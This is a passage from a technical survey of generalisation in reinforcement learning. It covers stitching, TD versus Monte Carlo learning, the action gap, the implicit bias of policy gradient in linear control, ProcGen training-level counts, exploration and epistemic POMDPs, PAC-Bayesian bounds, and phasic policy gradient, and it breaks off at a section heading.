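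This matters for *outcome-conditional behavioural cloning*, a popular way of turning reinforcement learning into supervised learning. The method takes a state s from a recorded episode, the action a that followed, and a state g that came later in the same episode. It then trains a goal-conditioned policy to choose a in state s when the goal is g, by following the gradient of log π(a|s, g). This is the policy gradient update with every advantage set to 1, so the method is a fair guide to what reinforcing successful actions achieves without a critic. In the counterexample, it trains the policy on state 2 with goal 5 and on state 1 with goal 4, but never on state 2 with goal 4. Temporal-difference learning can still learn to reach 4 from 2, because the value of reaching 4 spreads back from 4 to 3 and then to 2.

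Supervised learning has guarantees only for test examples from the same distribution as the training examples, and the pair (2, 4) isn't in that distribution. Ghugare and colleagues conclude that supervised methods have no guarantee of stitching, even with unlimited data. A supervised method can still stitch by accident, and a small experiment of theirs shows how.

Researchers trained a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts actions from a history of states, actions and goals, ten times on data from a five-state environment. Three of the ten runs could get from state 1 to goal 4, a pair that was not in the training data. In those three, the network had learned to go up whenever it was in state 1, whatever the goal. In the other seven, it had learned to go right whenever the goal was 4, whatever the state. Both rules fitted the training data, but only the first happened to work for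 the new pair. When the researchers changed the data so that the right action in state 1 depended on the goal, all ten runs failed. In a slightly larger environment, the same kind of change reduced the number of successful runs from ten out of ten to none.

For larger tests, many researchers use mazes from D4RL, a public collection of recorded episodes. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs used for testing in these mazes already occur in the training data, so a high score does not demonstrate stitching. They recorded new data in which each policy kept to its own region of a maze and the regions overlapped slightly, then tested agents with the start in one region and the goal in another. The agent was either a ball or a simulated four-legged "ant". The Decision Transformer and RvS, a supervised method that uses a fully connected network, both performed poorly.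 Ten times as much data barely helped the Decision Transformer in the ball mazes, and adding layers made no difference.

They create the missing pairs by replacing half of the goals during training. For each replacement, the method finds a state w close to the original goal g, possibly from another episode, and uses a state that came after w as the new goal. In the counterexample, one training example is "in state 2 with goal 3, go up". The other policy also passed through 3 and went on to 4, so the method can produce "in state 2 with goal 4, go up", which the data lacked.

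This *temporal data augmentation* raised the success rates of both methods in five of the six mazes. It also helped RvS in all four image-based tasks and the Decision Transformer in three of them. In one of those tasks, the agent had to collect two keys rather than reach a new place, and each recorded policy had collected only one of them. The largest improvement in any task was a factor of 2.5.

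The method's weakness is that it groups states by straight-line distance, between coordinates or even between raw images. Two positions on either side of a thin wall could fall into the same group, and the new examples would then train the agent to walk into the wall. The experiments also don't include a temporal-difference method, so they show that augmentation improves supervised learning but not how the result compares with learning values.

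### Stitching without a shared state

In the counterexample, both policies pass through exactly the same state, which rarely happens in large environments. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) compares an ant crawling over a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path rarely does. If two episodes share no states, temporal-difference learning can carry value from one to the other only when the network gives similar states similar values. It then depends on generalisation too, so it's no longer obvious that Monte Carlo learning must do worse.

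They call it *exact stitching* when the data contain a route from the start to some waypoint and another from that waypoint to the goal. In *generalised stitching*, the two routes have no waypoint in common. To test both, they built a grid on which an agent picks up boxes and puts them down on target cells. There are no walls and the agent can undo every move, so it cannot get stuck, but the boxes can be arranged in many ways: 560 for three boxes on a 4 × 4 grid, and more than a million for eight boxes on a 5 × 5 grid.

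The comparison used three algorithms. DQN, the deep Q-network from the Amidar experiment, normally uses temporal-difference learning, but the researchers also wrote a Monte Carlo version. C-learning trains a classifier to predict which states the agent will reach in future, and it also has both versions. Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) learns to recognise which states followed a given state and action in the same episode, and uses only Monte Carlo learning. Every agent trained for 500 million steps.

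**Exact stitching.** The researchers divided a 6 × 6 grid into quarters. In training, all boxes started in one quarter and belonged in a neighbouring one. In the test, they belonged in the diagonally opposite quarter, so the agent could succeed by making two familiar transfers in a row. With one box, DQN was nearly perfect in training and test, while the Monte Carlo versions of the other two algorithms already had large generalisation gaps. With more boxes, only DQN solved a noticeable share of the test tasks, and with four it solved none.

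DQN may decline because the agent does not have to move all the boxes into the neighbouring quarter before it continues. If it carries one box straight towards the goal while others are still at the start, it creates an arrangement that it has never seen in training. The researchers saw more failures of this kind as they added boxes. An efficient training episode keeps all the boxes within two neighbouring quarters. Every arrangement of one box satisfies this, but only 74% of arrangements do with two boxes, 41% with three, and 20% (11,736 of 58,905) with four. The agent explores during training and will have seen some of the others, but the share of unfamiliar arrangements must grow quickly.

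**Generalised stitching.** On a 5 × 5 grid, agents trained with some boxes already on their targets and were tested with none in place. For example, an agent trained on moving two boxes while a third was already in place, and then had to move all three. Monte Carlo learning generally did well, although the Monte Carlo version of DQN performed poorly. CRL and both versions of C-learning had fairly small generalisation gaps, and DQN with temporal-difference learning had almost none. CRL also did well with four boxes after training that required it to move only three. The gaps widened as more boxes started in place during training, with DQN with temporal-difference learning affected least.

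Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that Monte Carlo methods can stitch when the test keeps the agent among states it knows from training. That can't be the whole explanation, because these methods still had large gaps in the quarters test with one box, where the agent also stays among familiar states. The two tests probably differ in how far the new state-goal pairs are from those in training. Moving a third box is much like moving the first two, but a diagonal transfer is longer than any transfer in training and goes in a new direction.

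The pairs in the box-moving test may not all have been new, either. The algorithms learn from goals that the agent reached by accident as well as from those it was told to reach. If an agent moved the box that was already in place as well as the other two, the records contain a start and a later state that differ in the positions of all three boxes. This could have happened often, because throughout training the agents chose actions about as randomly as if they were picking evenly among three of the six available. The experiment therefore shows that Monte Carlo learning copes with harder tasks than the ones it was set, but it may not show that it copes with pairs it never met in any form.

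The researchers attributed the poor result for the Monte Carlo version of DQN to insufficient exploration, but the way they chose goals may also have contributed. Half of the replacement goals for DQN were random states. If an episode never reaches such a goal, its return for that goal is 0, so Monte Carlo training pushes the estimates for that goal towards 0, even if a good route exists. Temporal-difference training instead uses the estimate at the next state, which can be above 0 if another episode reached the goal from near that state.

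### More capacity and built-in distances

A larger critic helped both kinds of learning. The standard network had two layers of 256 units, while the large one had two blocks of four layers, with 1,024 units per layer. In the test with three boxes, the large critic raised test performance and narrowed the generalisation gap. CRL, the Monte Carlo version of DQN and the temporal-difference version of C-learning improved most. Bortkiewicz and colleagues report that the critic's size mattered more than the choice between the two ways of learning values.

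The large critic was tried only in the box-moving test, so this work doesn't show whether it would raise DQN above 0% with four boxes in the quarters. The result may not contradict the finding that extra layers did nothing for the Decision Transformer, because that network imitated recorded actions from a fixed dataset, whereas these critics learned from fresh episodes, where a better critic also leads to better data. The box-moving test may also be easier. Finding out which of these differences matters would require an experiment that varies them one at a time.

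Building stitching into the critic's architecture did not work. The distance from a start to a goal can never exceed the distance to a waypoint plus the distance from there to the goal. A *quasimetric* network always satisfies this rule, but allows the distances there and back to differ. If it estimates that both halves of a route are short, it should therefore not estimate that the goal is far away. In the box-moving test, replacing CRL's distance with a quasimetric slowed learning, lowered the success rate and widened the gap. The researchers suspect that the flexibility to represent different distances in each direction hurt performance in a grid where every route is as long as its reverse.

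None of these agents had a separate policy network. They sampled actions with probabilities that depended on the estimated Q values, so the experiments test how critics generalise. An agent with a policy network could have an excellent critic and still act badly with a new goal, because its policy must generalise too. Bortkiewicz and colleagues leave open whether it would. Their results also come from one small grid with a single reward for finishing.

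### Why the right action can be easier to learn than its value

To act well, an agent only needs to rank the best action first. For example, if the true Q values of two actions are 100 and 90, it only needs to rank the first action above the second.

| | Best action | Other action | Mean squared error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 100 | 90 | | |
| Critic A | 160 | 150 | 3,600 | right |
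| Critic B | 94 | 96 | 36 | wrong |

Critic B is a hundred times better by the usual measure of error, and it picks the wrong action. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two estimates, then

$$\hat Q_1 - \hat Q_2 = (Q_1 - Q_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

An error that both estimates share doesn't affect the choice. The agent chooses wrongly only if the difference between the errors is large enough to reverse the difference between the true values. The difference between the true values of the best and second-best actions is called the *action gap*. If every estimate is off by less than half the action gap (here, less than 5), the agent always chooses correctly.

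When the gap between two actions' values is small, mistakes are likely but lose little value. Choosing an action worth 99.9 over one worth 100 loses 0.1. If no estimate is off by more than ε, a single wrong choice loses at most 2ε. Over a whole run the losses can add up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is ten times as much when γ = 0.9, but only if the agent makes the worst possible mistake at every step.

Action gaps tend to be small compared with the values in tasks with many steps, because the agent can usually undo one bad move. In the six-cell maze, the two-step detour west from J multiplied the value by γ², from 0.9 to 0.729, so the gap is 19% of the value. With γ = 0.99, the gap for such a detour is 2%. A critic's estimates must then be accurate to within 1% to guarantee that they rank forwards above backwards, while a policy can store the same ranking as a single preference.

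The best policy is also often a simpler function of the state than its value is. Suppose an agent is trained in corridors of different lengths, where every floor tile has an arrow pointing towards the exit and the agent sees only the arrow on its own tile. Following the arrow is the best policy in every corridor, including corridors longer than any in training. The value, however, depends on the distance to the exit, which the agent can't see. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for leaving, the value is 1 next to the exit and 0.39 ten steps away. A critic that also sees only the arrow can at best predict an average over the training corridors, say 0.6, and that average will be too high in longer corridors.

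The policy can still learn from this poor critic. On every step except the last, the advantage estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.06, whether the agent walked with the arrow or against it. Because this estimate is the same for every action, it has no effect on the policy on average. The step into the exit, where the agent always follows the arrow, has an estimate of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. If the policy uses the same parameters for arrows everywhere, it can learn from these last steps alone to follow arrows in corridors the agent has never entered.

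A critic can look more accurate during training than it really is. If each training corridor has its own wall colour, a critic that sees the walls can reduce its error by learning the average value for each colour. Those averages are useless in a new corridor, which is one reason to be careful about letting the policy and the critic share a network.

### When values are easier to learn than actions

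It is just as easy to build a case where the learned values stay correct and the learned policy fails. An agent is in a corridor with the exit at the right-hand end, and has one button that moves it left and another that moves it right. After training, somebody swaps the buttons. The exit is as far away as before, so V is unchanged in every cell, but the trained policy presses the wrong button in every cell and never gets out. An agent that had learned V and a model of what each button does would only have to correct the model, which it could do by pressing each button once away from the ends of the corridor.

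| Change after training | Best button | V under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for leaving is ten times larger | same | ten times larger |
| Corridor is twice as long, exit still on the right | same | lower where the exit is further away |
| Buttons swapped | opposite everywhere | same |
| Exit moved to the left-hand end | opposite | reversed from end to end |

Whether a policy or learned values carry over better depends on what changes between training and use. A policy carries over better when the right actions stay the same but rewards or distances change. If each state keeps its value but the actions needed to reach it change, learned values carry over better, provided the agent can work out the new actions. In the last row of the table, neither carries over unless the policy or the critic has learned to take the exit's position into account.

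A model of the environment supplies those means. If f(s, a) is the model's prediction of the state that follows action a in state s, the agent can choose

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V(f(s,a))\,\big]$$

With a model and a critic, an agent can find an action that no reward has ever reinforced. In s6, the agent had never tried the step to s2. If the model correctly predicts that this action leads to s2, and the critic has learned that s2 is worth 10 to an agent that acts well there, the agent takes the step at its first opportunity. Neither a table of action preferences nor a table of Q values would have led it to take this step. The planning policies that Ståhlberg and colleagues trained had a related advantage. They received a list of the possible next states, so they did not have to learn what each action does.

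The calculation needs both a correct model and correct values for states that the agent may never have visited, and it steers the agent towards whichever state has the most inflated estimate. Looking further ahead makes the calculation depend less on the critic. After ten predicted steps with γ = 0.9, an error in V shrinks to 35% of its size. But with four actions there are about a million ten-step sequences to compare, and the model's errors build up along each one.

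One can also do this calculation during training and teach the policy to copy the result, so that the finished agent needs neither the model nor the critic. Bortkiewicz and colleagues similarly suggest that a policy network could learn to reproduce the stitched routes obtained from their critics. This trains the policy directly on actions the agent never tried, but only in the states and for the goals included in that training.

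## Choosing the states to train on

Many policies can do equally well in the training states but differ in other states. In the six-cell maze, the always-east policy and the green-seeking policy both earned 0.81, and only a visit to N could distinguish them. The policy the agent learns depends on the training algorithm and on the states it visits during training. The person running the training has some control over those states.

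### Linear control, where one can calculate the answer

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, chose a setting simple enough to work out what policy gradient learns. The state x is a list of D numbers that changes at each step according to

$$x_h = A x_{h-1} + B u_{h-1}$$

The matrix A describes what the system does by itself, u is the agent's action (the "control"), and B translates actions into changes of state. The policy, which engineers call a controller, is a single matrix K that sets u = Kx. A run of H steps costs

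$$\sum_{h=0}^{H} \|x_h\|^2$$

so the agent should bring the state to zero and keep it there. Large controls cost nothing and B is invertible, so a good controller can do this in one step. It succeeds from a state x exactly when (A + BK)x = 0.

A case with D = 2 shows why training leaves K undetermined. Let A swap the two numbers in the state, and let B leave the controls unchanged. The agent always starts in (1, 0), which would become (0, 1) without any control, so the best control is (0, −1). This determines the first column of K. The second column gives the control in (0, 1), but a controller that cancels (1, 0) at once never reaches that state. Every possible second column therefore gives the same minimal training cost.

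Razin and colleagues measure extrapolation by testing the controller on directions orthogonal to all the training starts. Their *optimality measure* is the average of ‖(A + BK)x‖² over a set of perpendicular unit vectors x that spans those directions. Their *cost measure* is the cost of whole runs from those vectors minus the minimum possible cost. They divide each measure by its value for a reference controller that is perfect at the training starts and outputs zero in the orthogonal directions, so 1 means no extrapolation and 0 means perfect extrapolation.

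Policy gradient starts here from K = 0 and follows the exact gradient of the training cost, which Razin and colleagues calculate from the known A and B instead of estimating it from sampled actions. In the swapping system with H = 2, the first run goes through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The control in (1, 0) affects both later states, while the control in (0, 1) affects only the last one, so the gradient for the control in (0, 1) is half as large. With a step size of ¼, one update sets the control in (1, 0) to the ideal (0, −1) and the control in (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0), which is half the ideal. From (0, 1) the next state is now (0.5, 0) instead of (1, 0), so the optimality measure is 0.25. The agent passed through (0, 1) only in the first run, before it had learned the ideal control in (1, 0), and training ends after this update because the cost from (1, 0) can't fall any further.

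Now let A leave the state alone instead of swapping its numbers. Every run from (1, 0) then consists of multiples of (1, 0), the control in (0, 1) stays at zero, and both measures stay at 1. Razin and colleagues prove the general rule: the learned controller outputs zero in every direction orthogonal to all the states the agent met in training, including those along the way. Each gradient step can only add combinations of visited states to the rows of K. (In the terms used earlier, two orthogonal states have no gradient overlap under a linear controller.)

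Their positive result concerns a larger version of the swapping system, in which A carries the agent from the first direction to the second, and so on through all D directions and back to the first. The agent always starts in the first direction, and H is a multiple of D. With a suitable step size, policy gradient converges to a controller whose error relative to no extrapolation is, on both measures, at most

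$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

For D = 5, the bound is 0.64 at H = 5 and 0.026 at H = 45. Their formula for the controller also lets us calculate the error in each direction. After one step from a start in direction d, a fraction 2(d − 1)/(H + D) of the initial state's length remains, and the table gives the squares of these fractions.

| Starting direction | H = 5 | H = 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
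| 3 | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.026 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.012 |

The bound is therefore the error in the direction that the agent reaches last, and the optimality measure is less than half the bound. Longer runs help because they pass through every direction more often. But the column for H = 45 contains theoretical values. In the experiments with D = 5, Razin and colleagues could not train controllers reliably once the horizon was much longer than 8.

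Copying correct actions at the training starts would not have produced this extrapolation. Gradient descent on a linear regression finds the solution with the smallest norm when it starts from zero. Among controllers that are perfect at the training starts, that solution is the reference controller, which doesn't extrapolate. An agent taught only the right control for (1, 0) would therefore have no response in (0, 1). The reinforcement learner does better because its early mistakes take it to (0, 1).

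### Random systems and neural networks

Nobody would expect a real system to visit its directions in such an orderly way. For a more typical case, Razin and colleagues drew the entries of A from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D. From any non-zero start, the first D states of an uncontrolled run then almost surely span the whole space. They prove that a single policy gradient step with step size η brings the expected optimality measure down to at most

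$$1 - \eta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{D}$$

times its expected value for the reference controller.

The guaranteed improvement is tiny, though. The proof requires η to be at most 1/(4DH(H − 1)(4H − 1)!!), where the double factorial is the product of all odd numbers up to 4H − 1. With D = H = 5, that product is about 655 million, and the guaranteed reduction is about one part in 65 billion. A second version of the theorem holds with high probability instead of on average, but for H = 5 and a probability of 90% it needs a state with nearly 800 billion dimensions. Both versions cover only the first update, the optimality measure and Gaussian systems. They prove that some extrapolation occurs, but the evidence that there is enough to be useful comes from experiments. With D = H = 5, the controllers for random systems extrapolated substantially, though often less than those for the orderly system, which the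 theory does not explain.

Razin and colleagues also trained small neural networks on two simulated machines with non-linear physics. One network learned to balance a pendulum upright from two starting positions, half a radian to either side of the top. They then tested it from five other positions, including hanging straight down, and every run ended within about 0.04 radians of upright.

The other task was to hold a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, at a height of 1. The network was trained on starts at heights between 0.75 and 1.25, then tested on five unseen starts at 0.5. Three of the test runs ended within 0.04 of the target height, one ended at 0.88, and one ended at 0.50 with the quadcopter tilted and falling fast. A repeat of the experiment added five test starts at 0.25, and in all five the quadcopter was still falling when the run ended after one simulated second.

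An untrained quadcopter drops, so it passes through lower positions early in training, which fits the theory. But the network also brought the quadcopter close to the target from starts further to the side than any in training, where falling wouldn't take it, although it was still moving quickly at the end of some of those runs. Razin and colleagues conclude that non-linear systems need a better measure of exploration than a list of visited places. Their advice to choose the initial training states deliberately therefore has a proof only in the linear case and is a hypothesis for deep reinforcement learning.

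### When someone demonstrates the right actions

A similar question arises when the learner watches an expert. In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) consider an expert that controls a linear system by planning a fixed number of steps ahead, taking the first planned action and then planning again. The learner knows A and B, sees the expert's actions in some states, and tries to infer the costs the expert is minimising.

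The expert's action at state x always has the form Mx + b. If an inferred objective reproduces all the observed actions, it also predicts the expert's action exactly at every state in the *affine hull* of the observed states. The affine hull of two points is the whole line through them, and the affine hull of three points that don't lie on a line is a plane. In a two-dimensional system, ten observations along a line therefore determine the expert's action only on that line, just as two would. Adding one observation off the line determines the action everywhere.

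This holds even when the observer can't recover the objective. Suppose the state x and the action are single numbers, the action is Mx + b, and the objective has three unknown parameters. If the expert's action is −0.5 at x = 1 and −1.5 at x = 3, then M = −0.5 and b = 0, so the action at x = 10 must be −5. No amount of data can determine the objective's three parameters, because the behaviour depends only on M and b.

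Outside the hull, the prediction error is at most the distance to the hull times the size of the error in M. If the error in M has size 0.5 and the state lies 2 units from the hull, the predicted action is off by at most 1. The bound shows how the error can grow with distance, but the observer can't calculate it in practice without knowing the true M.

The result concerns imitation rather than reinforcement, since the observer is given the right action in every recorded state and never learns from a reward. Jin and colleagues characterise the states in which the data determine the right action. Razin and colleagues study what policy gradient does in states where the initial states used in training don't determine the action, and their agent has to find the right actions by itself. In both cases, a new training state is valuable if it adds a new direction, but adds little or nothing if it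 lies along a direction already covered.

### How many levels an agent needs

Nobody can count the directions in a video game in advance, so researchers have varied the number of training levels and measured the result. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun for this purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each level from a random seed. The agent starts at the far left, must avoid obstacles, and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right. In later experiments, researchers moved the coin to find out what agents had learned to pursue.

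In the experiment, agents trained with PPO on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one more agent got a fresh level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, so a larger set meant less practice on each level. With fewer than 4,000 levels, the agents did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, where the agent had an average of 16,000 steps per level, enough for at least 16 attempts at each. The agent with fresh levels saw about two million levels in training and did best on new ones.

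*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment on all 16 ProcGen games, training agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and unseen levels. Once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the training score in many of the games, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually lowers it. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to easier levels preparing the agent for harder ones, which requires generalisation within the training set.

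In a further experiment, Cobbe and colleagues showed how misleading a training score can be. The agent played levels in a fixed order, moving to the next level when it succeeded and returning to the first when it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, though it rarely got past the twentieth. Testing it on levels in random order showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

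These counts come from PPO agents with convolutional networks from 2018 and 2019, and larger networks generalised better in both studies. There is no reason to expect the figure of 10,000 levels to hold for other agents. The comparison between small and large training sets still shows that training for longer on the same levels was a poor substitute for training on new ones.

### Why more exploration can help in new levels

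Someone with only 500 levels can still send the agent to more of the states within them by making it act more randomly. Cobbe and colleagues tested this in CoinRun by replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one in a fixed share of steps. In a separate experiment, they increased PPO's entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. The two changes improved results on new levels by similar amounts, and each helped more than any of the four methods borrowed from supervised learning: weight penalties, dropout, altered images and batch normalisation. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the agents with extra randomness trained for 512 million steps and those with weight penalties for 256 million.

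The six-cell maze illustrates one possible reason. Suppose one random move takes the agent into N and another takes it from there into the treasure room. The update makes going north in N more likely, which fits the green-seeking rule but not the always-east rule. If the network adopts the green-seeking rule, it will also succeed in a new maze where the green exit is just west of the start and always going east fails. The visit to N helps even though the new maze has no N, because it ruled out a policy that had fitted the other states by accident.

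Korkmaz makes exploration central to what she calls *base generalisation*, which compares two training algorithms by the returns their policies earn in the same environment after the same number of training steps. Neither algorithm can visit every state in that time, so which states each one visits greatly affects the comparison.

Occasional random actions extend coverage only a short way from the agent's usual route. If the agent picks at random among four moves in 10% of its steps, it makes a particular wrong move 2.5% of the time, and three particular wrong moves in a row about once in 64,000 attempts. Reaching distant parts of a level takes more deliberate exploration, such as rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, or having it only explore at the start of an episode and then learn from wherever it ends up.

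Wider coverage doesn't guarantee generalisation. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier maze experiments in which random starting positions and "sticky" actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action, often failed to prevent memorisation. A large network can memorise the right move in the additional states too. Cobbe and colleagues' own result may have another cause, because random actions disrupt memorised sequences of moves even if they lead to few new places. They expect the benefit to vary between environments and to be smaller where chance already plays a large part.

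### When the best policy for a new level has to hedge

An agent trained on few levels may face a new level that follows different rules, and it may not be able to tell which rules apply from the level's appearance. More exploration within the training levels won't solve this problem.

Suppose every level has a door with two buttons and a picture on the wall. The left button opens the door in 70% of levels and the right button in the others. The picture is different in every level and has no connection with the buttons. Pressing the wrong button only wastes a step. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9.

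| Behaviour | Average return, training levels | Average return, new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised button for each picture | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Left every time | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Left with probability 0.63 at each step, otherwise right | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Left first, then right if the door stays shut | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The figure of 0.58 is based on the assumption that the memorising network chooses left for an arbitrary 70% of new pictures. It is then right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and otherwise keeps pressing the wrong button. The best policy for new levels tries the likelier button first and switches if that fails, for an average return of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. Training on a fixed set of levels favours memorising the pictures instead, because that earns 1.00 on those levels.

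In each training level, the picture is enough to tell a well-trained agent what to do. In a new level, the agent lacks a relevant fact, namely which button works, so for the agent the new level is only partly observed. Researchers call this situation an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state, and "epistemic" means that the missing part is knowledge the agent would have had with more training levels. The best policy for a new level maximises

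$$\sum_i p_i\, J_i(\pi)$$

where p_i is the probability, given the training levels, that the new level follows rules i, and J_i(π) is the policy's expected return under those rules.

When an agent observes the full state, at least one of the best policies uses neither memory nor randomness. But here, the best policy in the table needs to remember that it has already pressed the left button. Without memory, the best option is to choose at random in the right proportions, which still avoids getting stuck. This may be another reason the entropy bonus helped in CoinRun, since it discourages a policy from putting all its probability on one action.

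Hedging by trial and error only works if the agent can recover from a mistake. If the wrong button ended the episode, pressing left every time would again earn 0.70, but the random mixture would earn only 0.55. In CoinRun a collision kills the character, so an uncertain agent would do better to wait or look around than to jump at random.

Training on more levels can remove the need to hedge if the picture contains a clue. Suppose the frame is red wherever the right button works. A network trained on only three levels might just as easily rely on some other detail of the pictures. Most accidental clues stop working when there are thousands of levels, but the colour of the frame remains reliable.

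### What a performance guarantee covers

A guarantee for a particular trained policy would be more useful than a general argument about coverage. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derive a lower bound on future return from T recorded episodes of H steps each. The bound applies to a distribution ρ over policy parameters, so to an average over many similar policies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

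$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[V_{\pi_\theta}] \ge \hat V - \sqrt{\frac{R_{\max}^2(1-\gamma^{2H})}{T(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\mu)+\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\right)}$$

V̂ is the average return in the recorded episodes, reweighted because another policy may have collected them. R_max is the largest reward in one step. The KL term measures how much ρ differs from μ, a distribution that does not depend on those episodes. The *mixing time* τ is roughly the number of steps after which the agent's state no longer depends on where it started. A long mixing time makes successive steps less informative, which weakens the guarantee.

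With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99, long episodes, a mixing time of 100 steps, a KL term of 50, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 episodes, the bound is about 16 below the recorded return, on a scale where the maximum is 100. Four times as many episodes would halve that gap. According to Zitouni and colleagues, the data needed under earlier bounds of this kind grew with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, a factor of 100 million at γ = 0.99, while under their bound it grows with 1/(1 − γ), a factor of 100. On simulated robots, their bound became tighter during training.

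The mixing time is a weak point because one has to estimate it. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly correlations between rewards at different times decay, and they err towards high values. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee is too strong.

The bound covers new episodes with the same environment and the same distribution of starting states. It weights each state by how often the policies visit it, so it guarantees nothing about any individual unseen state. It extends to new levels only if each recorded episode used a level drawn independently from the distribution of interest. If the episodes repeatedly used the same 500 levels, the bound covers only those levels. In the six-cell maze, enough recorded episodes from S would certify the always-east policy, even though that policy fails completely in N.

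## Checking value estimates and limiting their effect on the policy

In the corridors with arrows, a critic could lower its training error by memorising wall colours that don't predict value in a new corridor. If the critic shares a network with the policy, the policy may come to depend on those colours too.

### Two levels that need the same move

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Ninja, a ProcGen game where the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal that is always to the right. Two levels start with the same layout, but one has a black background and the other blue. The best first move in both is to the right. A PPO agent finished the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. With their discount factor of 0.999, the first screen is worth about 10 × 0.999²⁴ = 9.76 in the black level and 9.51 in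 the blue one. The end of the level is out of sight, so a critic can get both values right only by recognising the level, for instance from its background.

A critic can also memorise which levels are dangerous, and this can probably reduce its error by more than memorising which are long. The PPO agent averaged 7.3 on its Ninja training levels, so it failed in about a quarter of its attempts.

Raileanu and Fergus tracked the critic's value estimate through single episodes. In an agent trained on 200 levels, the estimate rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, as it would if the critic could predict how many steps were left. The estimate did not rise this way in an agent trained on 10,000 levels. They also found that, in most games, agents with larger value errors did better on new levels. This correlation does not show that one caused the other, because the agents were trained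 on different numbers of levels, and training on more levels both improves the policy and makes values harder to memorise.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) describes a task in which the policy and the critic need entirely different information. The agent inspects parts on an assembly line and should accept the good ones and reject the defective ones. Suppose each correct decision earns 1, γ is 1 and five parts remain. The value for a perfect agent is then 5 whether the next part is good or defective, so features that record only the value omit whether to accept the part. The critic needs to know how many parts remain, which can't be worked out from features that record only the right decision.

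They also give a bound on how much a policy can lose when its features reveal which training level the agent is in:

$$R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{all}} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z;L)}$$

The left-hand side is the average return on the training levels minus the average over all possible levels. |L| is the number of training levels, and D is twice the largest possible return. I(Z; L) is the *mutual information* between the policy's features and the level. It is 0 if the features contain no information about the level and ln |L| if they always identify it.

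If returns are at most 10 and the features always identify the level, the bound allows a generalisation gap of up to 4.6 with 200 training levels and 0.86 with 10,000. Recognising the level therefore does limited damage if there are enough levels, which fits the results on the number of training levels. The bound is only an upper limit, so a policy that recognises every level may still generalise well.

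### Sharing features without sharing every update

PPO agents that learn from pixels usually have one network with separate outputs for the policy and the critic. Training either output also updates the layers they share, so training the critic can change the policy. Suppose the shared layers compute a feature that equals u on a black background and −u on a blue one, with u starting at 0. The critic adds the feature to its estimate, and the policy adds half of it to its score for going right. If returns are 1 above average on black and 1 below average on blue, training the critic moves u to 1. The probability of going right then changes from 0.50 to 0.62 on black and to 0.38 on blue, although going left on blue earned no extra reward. Later policy updates can correct this in the training levels, but may do so using other details of those levels.

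One remedy is to train separate networks for the policy and the value function. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) tried this with PPO on ProcGen in *Phasic Policy Gradient* and concluded that sharing a network was critical there. Raileanu and Fergus report that PPO with separate networks made no visible progress in many of the games. They think a network can't learn much about images from the policy gradient because it is too sparse and noisy, while value errors provide a steadier signal.

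*Phasic policy gradient* (PPG) is a compromise between the two designs. For 32 rounds, the agent collects episodes and trains a policy network and a separate critic with PPO. Then, in an auxiliary phase, it trains an extra output of the policy network to predict the value targets stored during those rounds. A penalty on changes in the action probabilities keeps the policy's behaviour roughly the same. The extra output is used only to train the policy network's features. In the original experiments, each auxiliary phase used about two million states.

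PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game. One pass over each batch was close to optimal for training the policy, while more value training in the auxiliary phase kept improving results up to about six passes. Running the auxiliary phase too often made results worse. Cobbe and colleagues also built a single-network version, in which the critic's errors could change the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase. It did almost as well as the two-network version. So the number of networks seems to matter less than when value errors change the policy's features and how much data those errors come from.

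PPG's designers wanted faster learning, but the method also improved generalisation. The two teams that did best on generalisation in a 2020 ProcGen competition both used variants of PPG, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021).

### Predicting the advantage instead of the value

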